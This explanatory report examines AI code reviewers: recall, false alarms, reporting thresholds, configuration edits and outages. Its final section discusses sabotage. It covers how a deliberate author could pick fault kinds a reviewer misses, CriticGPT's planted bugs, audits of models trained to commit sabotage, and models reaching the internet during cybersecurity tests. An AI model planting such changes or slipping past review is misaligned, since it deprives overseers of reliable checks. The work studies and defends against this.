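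The researchers suggest that the models had learned a shortcut. In their collection of real vulnerabilities, most of the faulty code was within the first 10,000 characters of its file, so a model trained on similar examples could do fairly well by favouring the top of the file. The prompt may also have contributed because it asked for one faulty line, so a model could report a harmless but suspicious line near the start instead of the real fault further down. A reviewer that can list several findings could report both.

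More recent tests on long texts have mostly found that models do worst with information in the middle, though none of these tests involve code review. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that answers from a restricted set of options. In texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, all three models were least accurate when the one sentence that supported the right answer was near the middle, where Jev's accuracy fell to 80.4%.

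The effect of position can reverse with the task. In *MGAL* (2026), models did worst in the middle on questions about words and paragraphs, but most did best there when they had to fill in a missing sentence. The researchers think the models relied on overlapping words and simple connectors in the surrounding text, so they do not take the better results as a sign of good reading.

Position may also explain some of what looks like an effect of length. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) gave a model 20 documents, one of which contained the answer to a question, and varied that document's position. The model was most accurate when the document came first. When the researchers kept it first and varied the total from 10 to 30 documents, accuracy barely changed. They tested one model on 40 questions and warn that the result may not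 hold for longer texts. But it suggests that a long diff could be risky partly because more of its lines fall in positions where the model is less accurate.

Performance was worst at the end for one set of older models and in the middle for several newer ones, though on at least one task it was best in the middle. This evidence is too mixed to justify telling a team to put its riskiest file first. Nobody seems to have published the experiment that would settle the question for current AI reviewers, which is to move the same bug through the files of a real pull request and count how often the reviewer reports it. A team can run a small version by reviewing old pull requests with known bugs several times in the usual file order and several times in reverse. The repeats are necessary because, as the Snyk results suggest, a reviewer's findings can change between runs even when the order stays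 the same.

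## Problems noticed but not reported

An AI reviewer can find a bug and not report it. Every AI reviewer has a reporting threshold, a level of confidence and importance that a finding must reach before the reviewer posts it. The threshold may come from the reviewer's instructions, its training or a separate filter that discards weak findings.

Suppose the model reviewing the shop's payment edit finds four possible problems: the dropped check, a risk that customers could pay three times, a log message that is too vague and a new test that is too narrow. If its instructions are to report only problems that are serious and certain, it might post just the dropped check. If they are to report everything, it posts all four, and a busy reader may overlook the triple payment.

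### Setting the threshold

According to Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, a model given an instruction such as "be conservative" may investigate the code just as thoroughly but leave out bugs it considers too minor to report. Newer models may follow such instructions more faithfully, so a team that upgrades its model could see recall fall even though the new model is better at finding bugs.

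The guide gives no figures, but in CRBugBench, Opus 4.8 did catch more bugs when asked for a fuller list. Opus 5 did not, although Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* repeats the warning for that model.

Anthropic advises developers to ask for every finding, with a confidence level and a severity, and to filter the list in a separate step. The team can then also read the discarded findings and count the real bugs among them, which it can't do when one model finds and filters bugs in a single step. Anthropic built its own review product along these lines, with agents that search for bugs in parallel, check them to remove false alarms and rank the rest. In the company's own use, 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines received findings, with an average of 7.5, compared with 31% and an average of 0.5 for those with fewer than 50 changed lines.

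The right threshold for reporting a problem depends on who reads the findings. Trębacz and colleagues want the automated checks used in training code-writing models to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if those checks are oversensitive. They want the reviewer that comments on developers' pull requests to raise fewer false alarms, even if it misses more mistakes. Changing a reviewer's instructions trades recall against precision, but a better reviewer can improve both. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5.1-Codex, with access to the repository, had higher recall and precision than GPT-5.

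### Reviewing the same diff again

*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared single-pass and self-critical reviews on 174 pull requests, each with one known bug. In the single-pass review, the model read the diff once and listed its findings. In the self-critical review, it also reread the diff for bugs it had missed and revised the list. A judge model then sorted the comments into hits on the known bug, other valid suggestions and noise, with the first two counted as useful.

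The table also gives the results from the newer CR-Bench-v2, averaged over its three judges.

| Review | CR-Bench: bugs found | CR-Bench: useful comments | v2: bugs found | v2: useful comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single pass | 27.0% | 83.6% | 28.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.2, self-critical | 32.8% | 66.1% | 33.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, single pass | 18.4% | 74.3% | 23.4% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5 mini, self-critical | 27.6% | 47.7% | 33.7% | 72.6% |

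The paper's definitions imply that, in the original version, GPT-5.2 found 10 more bugs but wrote about 160 more noise comments, or 16 for each extra bug. GPT-5 mini found 16 more bugs but wrote about 35 more noise comments for each one.

CR-Bench-v2 did not reproduce this. Self-critical reviews found more bugs and had a larger share of useful comments, for these two models and for two open ones. The increase in bugs found is the more reliable result because it appears in both versions and under all three judges. However, GPT-5.2's gain in v2 was small enough that it could be due to chance.

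The amount of noise is much less certain. In v2, one judge rated 97.5% of GPT-5 mini's self-critical comments useful, while another gave that rating to 41.7% of the same comments. The judges were also told to choose "noise" only for comments that were really annoying or unhelpful, which encouraged generous ratings. Even if most comments are useful, reading them all can be a lot of work. Pereira and colleagues report that GPT-5.2's self-critical reviews contained about 1,600 comments, or nine per pull request and about 28 for every known bug found.

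It is also unclear how much of the gain came from looking again. The v2 instructions for the second look were to keep doubtful findings, on the grounds that reporting a possible bug is better than missing a real one. The second look therefore also lowered the threshold for reporting, so some of the extra bugs may be ones the model had noticed the first time but left out.

### How often reviewers reject sound code

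Judges disagree about noise partly because it can be hard to tell whether a comment on a real pull request is right. This is easier with small programs that have tests. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, took over 700 short Python tasks from three public benchmarks (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs), each with a written requirement, a correct program and a buggy one. Five models judged whether each program met its requirement. The simplest prompt asked for a yes or no, a longer one also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for a fix as well.

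These are the results for HumanEval's 164 tasks:

| Model | False alarm rate, verdict only | False alarm rate, with explanation and fix | Miss rate, verdict only | Miss rate, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
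| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |

Asking for a fix had much the same effect as lowering the threshold. GPT-4o caught 4 more buggy programs but rejected 77 more correct ones. Jin and Chen call this overcorrection, and suspect that asking for a repair biases the model towards finding something to repair. In their analysis of 4,190 rejections of correct programs, 48% of the models' reasons were broad claims of faulty logic, often without an example of a failing input. Another 14% cited a requirement that the task did not contain.

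But some of those rejections may have been right. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the experiment in November with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, after checking the benchmarks. The published code for MBPP defined its tests but never ran them, so any program that loaded would pass. Farrag removed programs whose labels failed stronger tests or could not be checked, and added Java versions of the HumanEval tasks. The final set had 424 programs labelled sound and 612 labelled buggy.

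The newer models accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs with every prompt. They rejected 10.6% of the correct programs when asked only for a verdict, 14.0% when also asked to explain, and 16.0% when asked for a fix as well. With the longest prompt, the share of correct programs rejected ranged from 5.2% for GLM 5.3 Flash to 27.4% for GPT-6 Luna.

Farrag then looked for inputs that would make the supposedly sound programs fail, and found real defects in 79 of them. Many were Java programs with faults such as integer overflow. With the labels corrected, the false alarm rate fell to 3.7% when the model gave only a verdict and 5.9% when it also gave an explanation and a fix. These rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag searched mainly among programs that a model had rejected, and some accepted programs may have undiscovered defects.

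Bad labels don't explain most of the improvement since Jin and Chen's study. With the longest prompt and the original scoring, the newer models rejected 20.3% of the programs labelled correct, compared with 60.7% for the older models. Better models are a likely reason, but the settings also changed. Before the final correction of the labels, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the sound programs and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%.

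Being able to run code did not prevent false alarms. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, rejected all 157 buggy HumanEval programs and 26 of the 143 correct ones. It ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews. In 168 of those reviews, it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only that, so it never tested whether the fault it had reported was real.

The longer reviews did often give developers usable explanations and fixes. Model judges found that 99.5% of the explanations for correct rejections identified the planted fault, and 93.1% of the proposed fixes passed the tests. But when the reviewer rejected a program that still counted as sound after the correction, 29% of its fixes failed the tests or did not run. A developer who applied such a fix without testing it could add a bug to a sound program.

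### Why small programs are an easy case

A miss rate of 1% is far lower than the rate on CRBugBench, where the best model missed more than a quarter of the bugs. Much of the gap comes from the programs behind the 1% figure, which are easier to review. Each is a short function that depends on little or nothing outside itself, and a written requirement states what it should do. The reviewer of a pull request often has only a vague title to go on and may need to read several other files.

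The format also helps the models because they must answer yes or no about every program, while a pull request reviewer can have a doubt and post nothing. The models may also have seen the correct solutions in training, because HumanEval and MBPP have been public since 2021. The 1% is therefore a poor estimate of how often AI reviewers miss bugs in real projects. The false alarm rates may also be higher or lower there.

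### Ten faults in a thousand edits

Precision falls when faults are rare, and Farrag's rates can illustrate how far. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 edits are faulty, and that a reviewer has 99% recall and the 14% false alarm rate that Farrag measured for reviews with an explanation:

true alarms = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

false alarms = 990 × 0.14 = 138.6

The team receives about 149 alarms, of which 10 are real. If each takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes about 25 hours, or two and a half hours per real fault. The next table repeats the calculation with Farrag's corrected rates and for a hypothetical reviewer with a higher threshold.

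| Reviewer | Recall | False alarm rate | Faults caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With explanation, before final correction | 99% | 14.0% | 9.9 | 138.6 | 7% |
| With explanation and fix, corrected labels | 99% | 5.9% | 9.9 | 58.4 | 14% |
| Verdict only, corrected labels | 99% | 3.7% | 9.9 | 36.6 | 21% |
| Invented reviewer with a higher threshold | 70% | 1.0% | 7.0 | 9.9 | 41% |

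The hypothetical reviewer raises 17 alarms instead of 149, which many teams would prefer, but it also lets three faulty edits through without comment. Developers see every false alarm but don't see the unreported faults, at least until something breaks, so their complaints will tend to push up the threshold for reporting a problem.

### How developers respond to the comments

Developers still have to fix the bugs that AI reviewers report, and how often they act on AI comments varies widely across field studies. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied about 53,000 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex in 341 open-source Python projects. For 71% of the comments, a person marked the discussion as resolved or replied that they had dealt with the problem. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that authors changed their code after 52.7% of the AI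 reviewer's comments.

Other studies found lower acceptance rates. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined 31,073 pairs of reviews and developer responses involving CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer. Developers accepted 36.4% of the reviews, rejected 56.3%, and discussed the rest. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) covered 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects and found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes AI agents suggested, a significantly lower rate than for human reviewers' suggestions.

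These studies measured different things. A developer who agrees with a comment but writes a different fix has acted on it without adopting the suggested code. Marking a discussion as resolved may only mean that someone wanted to clear it away. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) makes this point about figures such as the 73.8% of automated comments resolved in a deployment at Beko, a home appliance maker. Such a rate counts events in the review tool, so someone would have to check the revised code to know whether the problems were gone.

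A rejected comment isn't necessarily wrong. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments, and the two most common explanations were that the suggestion was incorrect and that the developer had designed the code that way on purpose. Developers were also more likely to act on comments that included a code suggestion, and less likely to act on long, complicated ones.

These rates, like the share of findings that Anthropic's engineers mark as incorrect, are at best a rough guide to precision and don't measure recall.

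They do matter for what reaches users, though. In the example of 1,000 edits, the reviewer correctly flagged about 10 faulty ones. If developers acted on 52.7% of its alarms and couldn't tell the true ones from the false, they would fix only about five of the ten faults. They can probably do better, but the records seldom show how they decided. Of the 15,652 comments that Cynthia and colleagues found unresolved, only 1,056 had any reply. For the others, the discussion doesn't show whether the developer disagreed, meant to come back to the comment or never read it.

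## Configuration edits whose effect lies outside the diff

Almost all the evidence so far concerns program code. A configuration edit is often shorter and easier to read, but it can be harder to understand. When the shop's timeout falls from 30 seconds to 3, the diff shows the setting's name and its old and new values, but not what the change will do. That depends on whether the program that reads the setting applies the three seconds to each attempt or to all of them together. It also depends on the live system, because three seconds is plenty if the bank nearly always answers within one. Other settings matter too, such as a time limit on the shop's web server that could cut the customer off before the last attempt finishes.

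Tests often miss such faults because they run with their own settings. If the shop's tests never load `production.yaml`, they will pass no matter what number it contains.

Configuration errors cause many serious outages. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) found that they were the most common cause in outage reports from Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, and by a wide margin for outages that hit several regions. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), configuration errors accounted for 24.5% of incidents. About a quarter of those came from updates, for example when one component's new settings clashed with another component. These figures don't show how risky a typical configuration edit is, because they leave out edits that caused no trouble.

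Developers make a great many such edits, and AI agents now write some of them. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) collected 349,975 pull requests to infrastructure code, which describes the servers, networks and permissions that a tool should set up. CRBugBench provides little evidence of how well AI reviewers handle these edits because it left out review comments on configuration. Some review tools never pass configuration files to the model.

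### How a permission change took down Cloudflare

On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions stopped much of the traffic through Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects a large number of websites. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, gives the company's own account:

1. At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare changed the permissions on a database cluster. Users could already read certain underlying tables indirectly. The change made this access explicit, so the database would now also list those tables when a user asked what columns existed. The aim was to control each user's queries more precisely.
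2. Every five minutes, another program asked the database for the columns of a table called `http_requests_features`. Its query named the table but not the database that held it. The answer had always covered one database, but now it also included columns from a second.
3. The program used the answer to write a "feature file", which lists the traits that a machine learning model uses to tell bots from people. The extra columns doubled the file's size.
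4. Cloudflare sent the new file to every machine in its network, as it did with each version.
5. The software on those machines had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. The new file had more than 200, and the newer version of the software crashed because it did not handle the resulting error.

(Doubling 60 gives only 120, so the published numbers don't quite fit together.)

Visitors to many websites saw error pages. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all services had recovered by 17:06.

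Cloudflare was rolling out the permission change to one part of the database cluster at a time. The gradual rollout did not contain the damage, because each bad file went to the whole network. It also made the fault harder to diagnose. The query sometimes ran on an updated part of the cluster and sometimes on an old one, so the network kept failing and recovering, and engineers at first suspected an attack.

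Prince does not reproduce the permission edit. Going by his description, someone who read it alone could have known that its purpose was to show users more information about tables they could already read, but would have had no reason to think about bots or a limit of 200. To predict the outage, they would have had to find the query, know that its results became a file for the whole network, and know what the software did with a file that was too long. An AI reviewer with access to all of Cloudflare's code might have found the query by searching for programs that ask for lists of columns. But it would have needed a reason to search, and would then have had to trace the effect through the file generator and into the software that handled traffic.

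The outage illustrates the problem but doesn't test AI review. Prince doesn't say who or what reviewed the change, and nobody has reported giving the same edit to a model.

Two of the weaknesses were much easier to see in the older code. The query didn't name its database, and the traffic software used `.unwrap()`, a command in the Rust programming language that crashes the program if an operation has failed. In a 2026 follow-up, Cloudflare describes written rules, one of which bans `.unwrap()` outside tests and build scripts. AI reviewers flag any code that may break the rules, and a person then has to look at it. Cloudflare says these rules would have stopped both the November outage and another in December.

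That is plausible, because a ban on one command gives a reviewer something specific to look for. But the company wrote the rules knowing what had gone wrong, and it gives no miss rate for the reviewers that enforce them. The ban would have applied to the earlier edit that introduced `.unwrap()`, but it would not have helped anyone reviewing the permission change.

### The Ciri experiments

*Configuration Validation with Large Language Models* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the first detailed test of language models as configuration checkers. The researchers built a system called Ciri around several existing models. Ciri gives the model a configuration file and worked examples, normally three faulty and one sound, and can add code that uses the settings. It asks the same question several times and keeps the most common answer. Ciri can also accept a diff, but the researchers measured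 its performance on configuration files.

They prepared 858 files for ten open-source systems, including the PostgreSQL database. Half the files had one planted fault and half had none. The table gives the results for four of the eight models. The false alarm rates are not in the paper, but follow from its recall and precision because the two halves were the same size:

false alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

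| Model | Faulty files flagged | Sound files flagged (approximate) | Faulty settings identified | Precision on settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 91% | 49% | 83% | 45% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89% | 55% | 81% | 44% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 89% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85% | 28% | 79% | 57% |

The high recall is therefore less impressive than it looks, because three of these models also flagged about half of the sound files.

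The models had an average F1 of about 0.8 on settings with the wrong format or an impossible value, such as an address containing 256 where the maximum is 255, but only about 0.3 on faults that involved another setting or the software's version. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.04 on settings that have an effect only when another setting is switched on. In one case that the models missed, two lines in a file for the HBase database were each valid on their own, but one set how often to renew security tokens and the other switched off secure authentication.

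The models were best at catching format and range errors, where a team needs them least because a conventional program can also check for these. The shop's timeout is harder to catch because three seconds is a valid value by itself.

Lian and colleagues also tried Ciri on 51 misconfigurations that had caused real failures. Claude 3 Opus found 45 and made only one incorrect report. Three of the six it missed involved other settings, and three depended on the environment, such as whether a file exists on a particular machine. Claude 3 Sonnet had the highest F1 on planted faults but found only 33 of the real ones, the fewest of the five models compared. A ranking based on planted faults may therefore be a poor guide to which model to use.

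A method that runs each system's own tests with the new settings found 41 of the 51. It took between 20 minutes and almost four hours per file, while Ciri took about a minute. But it could detect problems with the environment, which Ciri could not, and that is a good reason to use both.

All eight models date from 2024 or earlier. Current models would probably score higher, but better reading alone wouldn't let them determine whether a file exists on a machine they can't inspect.

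### Infrastructure code, Kubernetes and permissions

*Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 430 real files for Ansible and Puppet, two tools that set up servers automatically. Human reviewers had found security weaknesses, such as a password written directly into the file, in 341 of them. When the prompt only asked for a security analysis, GPT-4o found 42% of the weaknesses and Gemini found 51%. A longer prompt told the model to list the weaknesses typical of the tool and then check both the code and the comments for them. With this prompt, GPT-4o found about 90% of the weaknesses and Gemini about 67%. GPT-4o's precision was 84% on Ansible files and 96% on Puppet files.

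A better prompt looks less like a near-complete solution when the results are broken down by type of weakness. About nine tenths of GPT-4o's improvement came from two types that are visible in the text: passwords and other secrets, and comments, such as "TODO", that point to unfinished or unsafe work. GPT-4o became worse at spotting unnecessary administrator rights. In a separate set of short examples from the programming forum Stack Overflow, it found 12 of the 19 cases with the simple prompt and 7 with the longer one. The numbers are small, but the result makes sense, since the file may not show which rights the service needs.

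In *Towards Secure Cloud-Native Computing*, Ghorab and Saied (2026) trained four language models to recognise misconfigured files for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. They had no independent list of faults, so they counted a file as faulty if any of three rule-based scanners flagged it. A model with a perfect score would therefore only have reproduced the scanners' judgements, including their mistakes.

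Zhang, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *Configuration Defects in Kubernetes*, sorted 719 real defects into 15 categories and found that eight existing scanning tools could detect defects in only 8 of them. The checker they then wrote for two of the missing categories found 26 previously unknown defects that developers confirmed.

One example is a five-hour outage at Reddit in March 2023. The site's network settings referred to certain machines by a label containing the word "master", which Kubernetes stopped using in version 1.24. The network then sent traffic to a destination that did not exist. A setting like this can be correct when reviewed and become wrong after a software upgrade whose diff doesn't include it.

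Missing context can also produce false alarms. *λ_A* (2026) ran a rule-based checker on 835 configuration files for AI agents, and 46% of the warnings were false, partly because some of the items reported as missing were in the program code. In the CrewAI toolkit, for example, developers define an agent's tools in Python instead of in the configuration file. An AI reviewer that receives only the configuration could make the same mistake.

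Permission changes are the clearest example of the limits of reading a diff. In *Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments*, Elsharkawy (2026) created 207 pairs of events in Amazon's cloud. Both events in a pair involved the same permissions in the same environment, but one happened amid suspicious activity, such as a login without a second security check. A scoring model that used only the permissions necessarily gave both events the same score. A model that also used the activity logs ranked the suspicious event higher in 200 of the 207 pairs.

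Neither was a language model, and the 200 is partly a product of the design, because the formula that produced the models' target scores also used the context. The context also does not change what the permissions allow, only how urgently a person should investigate. But no reviewer can tell two events apart from text that is identical in both.

None of these experiments gave a language model a configuration diff and counted how many faults it reported. Apart from Yang, He and Zhou's work on instruction files for coding agents, there appears to be no published test of AI reviewers on configuration edits as opposed to whole files. Results for whole files could underestimate or overestimate how well reviewers do on edits. A diff shows which setting changed and its old value, which should help, but it may leave out other settings that the new value conflicts with.

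*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) studies edits, though it isn't specific to configuration. Engineers at Amazon's Prime Video linked past incidents to the code changes that caused them, and found that about 5% of the changes released to users led to an incident. Their system uses a language model to help describe each diff and a separate classifier to predict whether the change will cause an incident. A team can use these predictions to decide which edits need more care, but not to find what is wrong with them.

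### What other checks catch

Teams have four common ways to check a configuration edit besides reading it. A schema validator compares the file with a formal description of the allowed settings and their allowed values. Policy rules forbid particular choices, such as making a storage folder public. A preview calculates what the edit would create, change or delete. In a staged rollout, the team applies the edit to a small part of the live system first and watches what happens.

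The table suggests how each would have dealt with two of the examples. These are judgements and not measurements.

| Check | The shop's shorter timeout | Cloudflare's permission change |
|---|---|---|
| Schema validator | Misses it, because 3 is a valid number | Misses the change itself, but a limit on the feature file's length would have stopped the file |
| Policy rules | Catch it only if a rule sets a minimum timeout for payments | Miss it, though a rule about queries could have caught the older weakness |
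| Preview | Lists the new value but not the repeated payments | Catches it only if the preview includes the feature file |
| Staged rollout | Catches it only if the bank is slow at the time and someone is watching for duplicate charges | Catches it if the feature file is staged too |

Schema validators are more dependable than a language model for the settings they cover, because they check every one of them the same way each time. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) runs a schema-based tool before and after a language model repairs a file, since the model's repairs can break the required structure. But Lian and colleagues note that even mature projects leave many settings without a validator.

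A valid file can also be insecure. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) asked seven models to write code for Terraform, a widely used infrastructure tool. WizardCoder-33B's code passed Terraform's validation 77.8% of the time but never passed Checkov, a scanner that applies security rules. These rules also have gaps and differ between scanners. Under the most detailed security instructions, Claude Opus 4 had a pass rate of 23.1% with Checkov and 92.5% with Trivy, another scanner. A passed security scan therefore means little unless the reviewer knows which scanner was used and which rules it applied.

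Running the scanner on both versions of a file and comparing the results helps when reviewing edits. *IaC-Guard-V* (2026) does this for repairs by language models, recording every rule that the original file breaks in order to detect any new violations in the repaired one. But an edit can pass a scanner's checks without being sound. *TerraProbe* (2026) calls this a deceptive fix and adds further checks to address it, including a comparison of Terraform's previews.

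Previews are useful because a small edit can have large consequences. Renaming one item in a Terraform file, for example, can cause Terraform to delete a database and create an empty one. A preview would list the deletion, but the diff would show only the name change.

*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a later failure, in which a new cleanup task was supposed to request a list of customers' internet address blocks awaiting deletion. The request left a value blank, so the server returned all the blocks, and the task began deleting them. The code had passed review, and the tests had covered customers' actions but not the task running by itself. A preview of the deletions would probably have alerted someone, because it would have listed thousands of blocks instead of a handful.

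The task worked through the list gradually, so an engineer could stop it after 50 minutes, when Cloudflare had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks. A gradual change limits how far the damage spreads, but the damage can still be hard to undo. Restoring all the withdrawn blocks took another four hours.

Staged rollout is the only one of the four checks that doesn't require anyone to predict the fault. At the time of the November outage, Cloudflare already released software in stages, first to its own employees and then to a growing share of customers. But its configuration changes could reach 90% of its servers within seconds, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). Cloudflare has since extended staged rollout to most of its internal configuration changes. If a machine can't read a new file, it now keeps using the previous one where possible.

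Meta applies similar checks to every code and configuration change that enters its live systems. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares machines that have received a change with machines that have not, and usually reverses the change if the changed machines do worse. The system catches faults that passed all the earlier tests. Over one year, Meta reduced the system's false positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%, but that rate does not measure how many harmful changes the system misses.

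Some faults are hard for any staged rollout to catch. KL and colleagues describe faults that appear only after hours of traffic, faults that don't show clearly because the first stage is too small, and changes that harm another team's service. Choosing what to measure is also difficult. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that keep live systems running, includes a fault in which one program sends requests to a new port (a numbered connection point) while the receiving program still listens on the old one. The benchmark uses only configuration faults that still let programs start and report that they are ready, so a rollout that checked nothing else would miss them all.

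Limiting these checks to edits that look dangerous is also risky. *SENTRY* (2026) reports that many major incidents at financial institutions came from changes that had been rated low risk. The person requesting a change fills in a questionnaire, but may not know which other systems depend on it or whether similar changes have caused incidents before. An AI reviewer that sees only the diff lacks the same information, so its judgement that a configuration edit is minor is a weak reason to skip the staged rollout.

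## Changes made to do harm

The engineers behind the Cloudflare and Reddit outages were trying to keep their services running, but a change may also come from an attacker using a developer's stolen account, or from an AI agent pursuing its task in a way that nobody authorised. These edits go through the same review as everyone else's, though the same catch rates may not apply to them. Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% of the bugs in CRBugBench and may catch a different share of sabotage.

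That doesn't follow. Average recall on accidental bugs does not measure recall on changes whose author wants the reviewer to miss them.

### Why recall on accidents doesn't carry over

The argument has four premises:

1. A recall figure is an average over different kinds of fault, weighted by how often each kind occurs in the test.
2. Reviewers catch some kinds far more often than others. In CRBugBench, the odds of catching a bug were about 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the diff.
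3. Accidents happen without regard to the reviewer, but a deliberate author can choose which kind of change to make.
4. The author has some idea of which kinds the reviewer tends to miss.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a test contains three kinds of accidental fault.

| Kind of fault | Share of accidental faults | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% |
| B | 30% | 50% |
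| C | 10% | 10% |

Suppose 60% of the faulty changes in a test are of kind A, 30% are of kind B and 10% are of kind C, and a reviewer catches 90%, 50% and 10% of them respectively. Its average recall is 70%, but if an author makes only changes of kind C, the reviewer will catch 10% of them. A higher average may not help. A new model that caught every change of kind A but did no better on the other kinds would score 76% on the test and still miss 90% of the changes of kind C.

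The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because someone who plants a harmful change faces constraints that don't apply to accidental faults. The change has to do the intended damage, which rules out many faults that reviewers overlook because they are minor. It also has to fit into an edit with a believable purpose and get past tests and scanners. The attacker often doesn't know which model will review the edit, what its instructions are, or whether a person will read it too. An attacker who is caught may lose the account and put the whole project on alert, whereas a developer who makes a mistake just corrects it.

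In the example, if an author picks kind C half the time and the reviewer catches their other changes as often as it catches accidental errors, recall would be 40% (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 70%). Recall would be 70% for an author who knows nothing about the reviewer. It could be higher still, because harmful code often does something ordinary code has no reason to do, such as sending passwords to an outside server.

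The constraints are weaker when the same model writes and reviews the code, which Kerner's survey suggests is common. The author may then share the reviewer's blind spots and not have to guess them.

An AI reviewer's recall on harmful changes made by accident could be higher or lower than its recall on deliberate ones, and only tests with deliberate changes can show which.

### OpenAI's critic study

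In an early test of this kind, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to find problems in code that ChatGPT had written. OpenAI trains its models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and the raters were missing errors.

To get code with known bugs, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They could consult an AI critic, and the researchers asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

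The researchers didn't strictly enforce the rule, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler, both to themselves and to the critics. This is useful evidence on the fourth premise because it suggests that people who can see what a reviewer misses write bugs that are harder to catch. However, the paper doesn't compare recall with and without the rule, so the size of the effect is unknown. Many real attackers would also have less access to the reviewer than these contractors did.

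The result also qualifies the general finding that planted faults, such as Mahmud's small mechanical changes, are easier to catch than real ones. McAleese and colleagues found that their planted bugs were harder for people to spot than the natural ones in their comparison set, and more severe on average. This is partly because a person had already caught every natural bug in that set. But how hard a planted fault is to catch also depends on who plants it and what they are trying to achieve.

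CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT with a suitable prompt both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than other contractors who reviewed the same code. These reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience, spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code and could run it. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know some of the programming libraries involved. The researchers also say some people could surely beat the models, so the comparison is with typical paid reviewers, not experts.

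Critics that made more claims caught more bugs but also reported more that didn't exist. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's draft reviews caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false reports. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added new ones. A team can't assume that people will find what the model missed just because they have its review.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. The code was short, each task involved a single file, and most of CriticGPT's training examples contained planted bugs like those in the test. Trębacz and colleagues later wrote that CriticGPT had influenced their methods but was built for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment.

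### Audits for sabotage by models

More recent audits test whether an AI model is itself causing harm. They mostly examine transcripts of what an agent wrote and did instead of diffs. A transcript may reveal the agent's intentions as well as its edits, so the results are only indirect evidence about code review.

In January 2026, Anthropic reported a test with five models, three that it had trained to commit sabotage and two that were harmless. A human auditor working with an automated auditing agent identified all three sabotage models and flagged neither of the harmless ones. On its own, the agent identified only one. The human found the other two sabotage models by reading some of the transcripts that the agent had scored highest for concerning behaviour.

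The agent had therefore pointed to the right material without drawing the right conclusion. Similarly, many reviews in CRBugBench commented on the faulty file but didn't describe the bug. In both cases, a person learns more by also looking at what the AI singled out than by reading only its conclusion.

Three saboteurs are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably. An auditor with a 50% chance of identifying each one would find all three one time in eight. Anthropic also hadn't trained the models to hide what they were doing, so the test provides little evidence about how often an auditor would catch a saboteur that tries to hide.

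A different problem with larger audits is that nobody knows how many cases there are to find. Anthropic searched its records for incidents in which its models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests. A first scan picked out transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed 9.2 million of them. It found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity.

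Claude found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but this measures recall only on known cases. If Claude consistently overlooked some other type of incident, the search would have produced the same result. To estimate recall on unknown cases, Anthropic would need people to check a random sample of the transcripts Claude cleared. These incidents are so rare that even a large sample might contain none.

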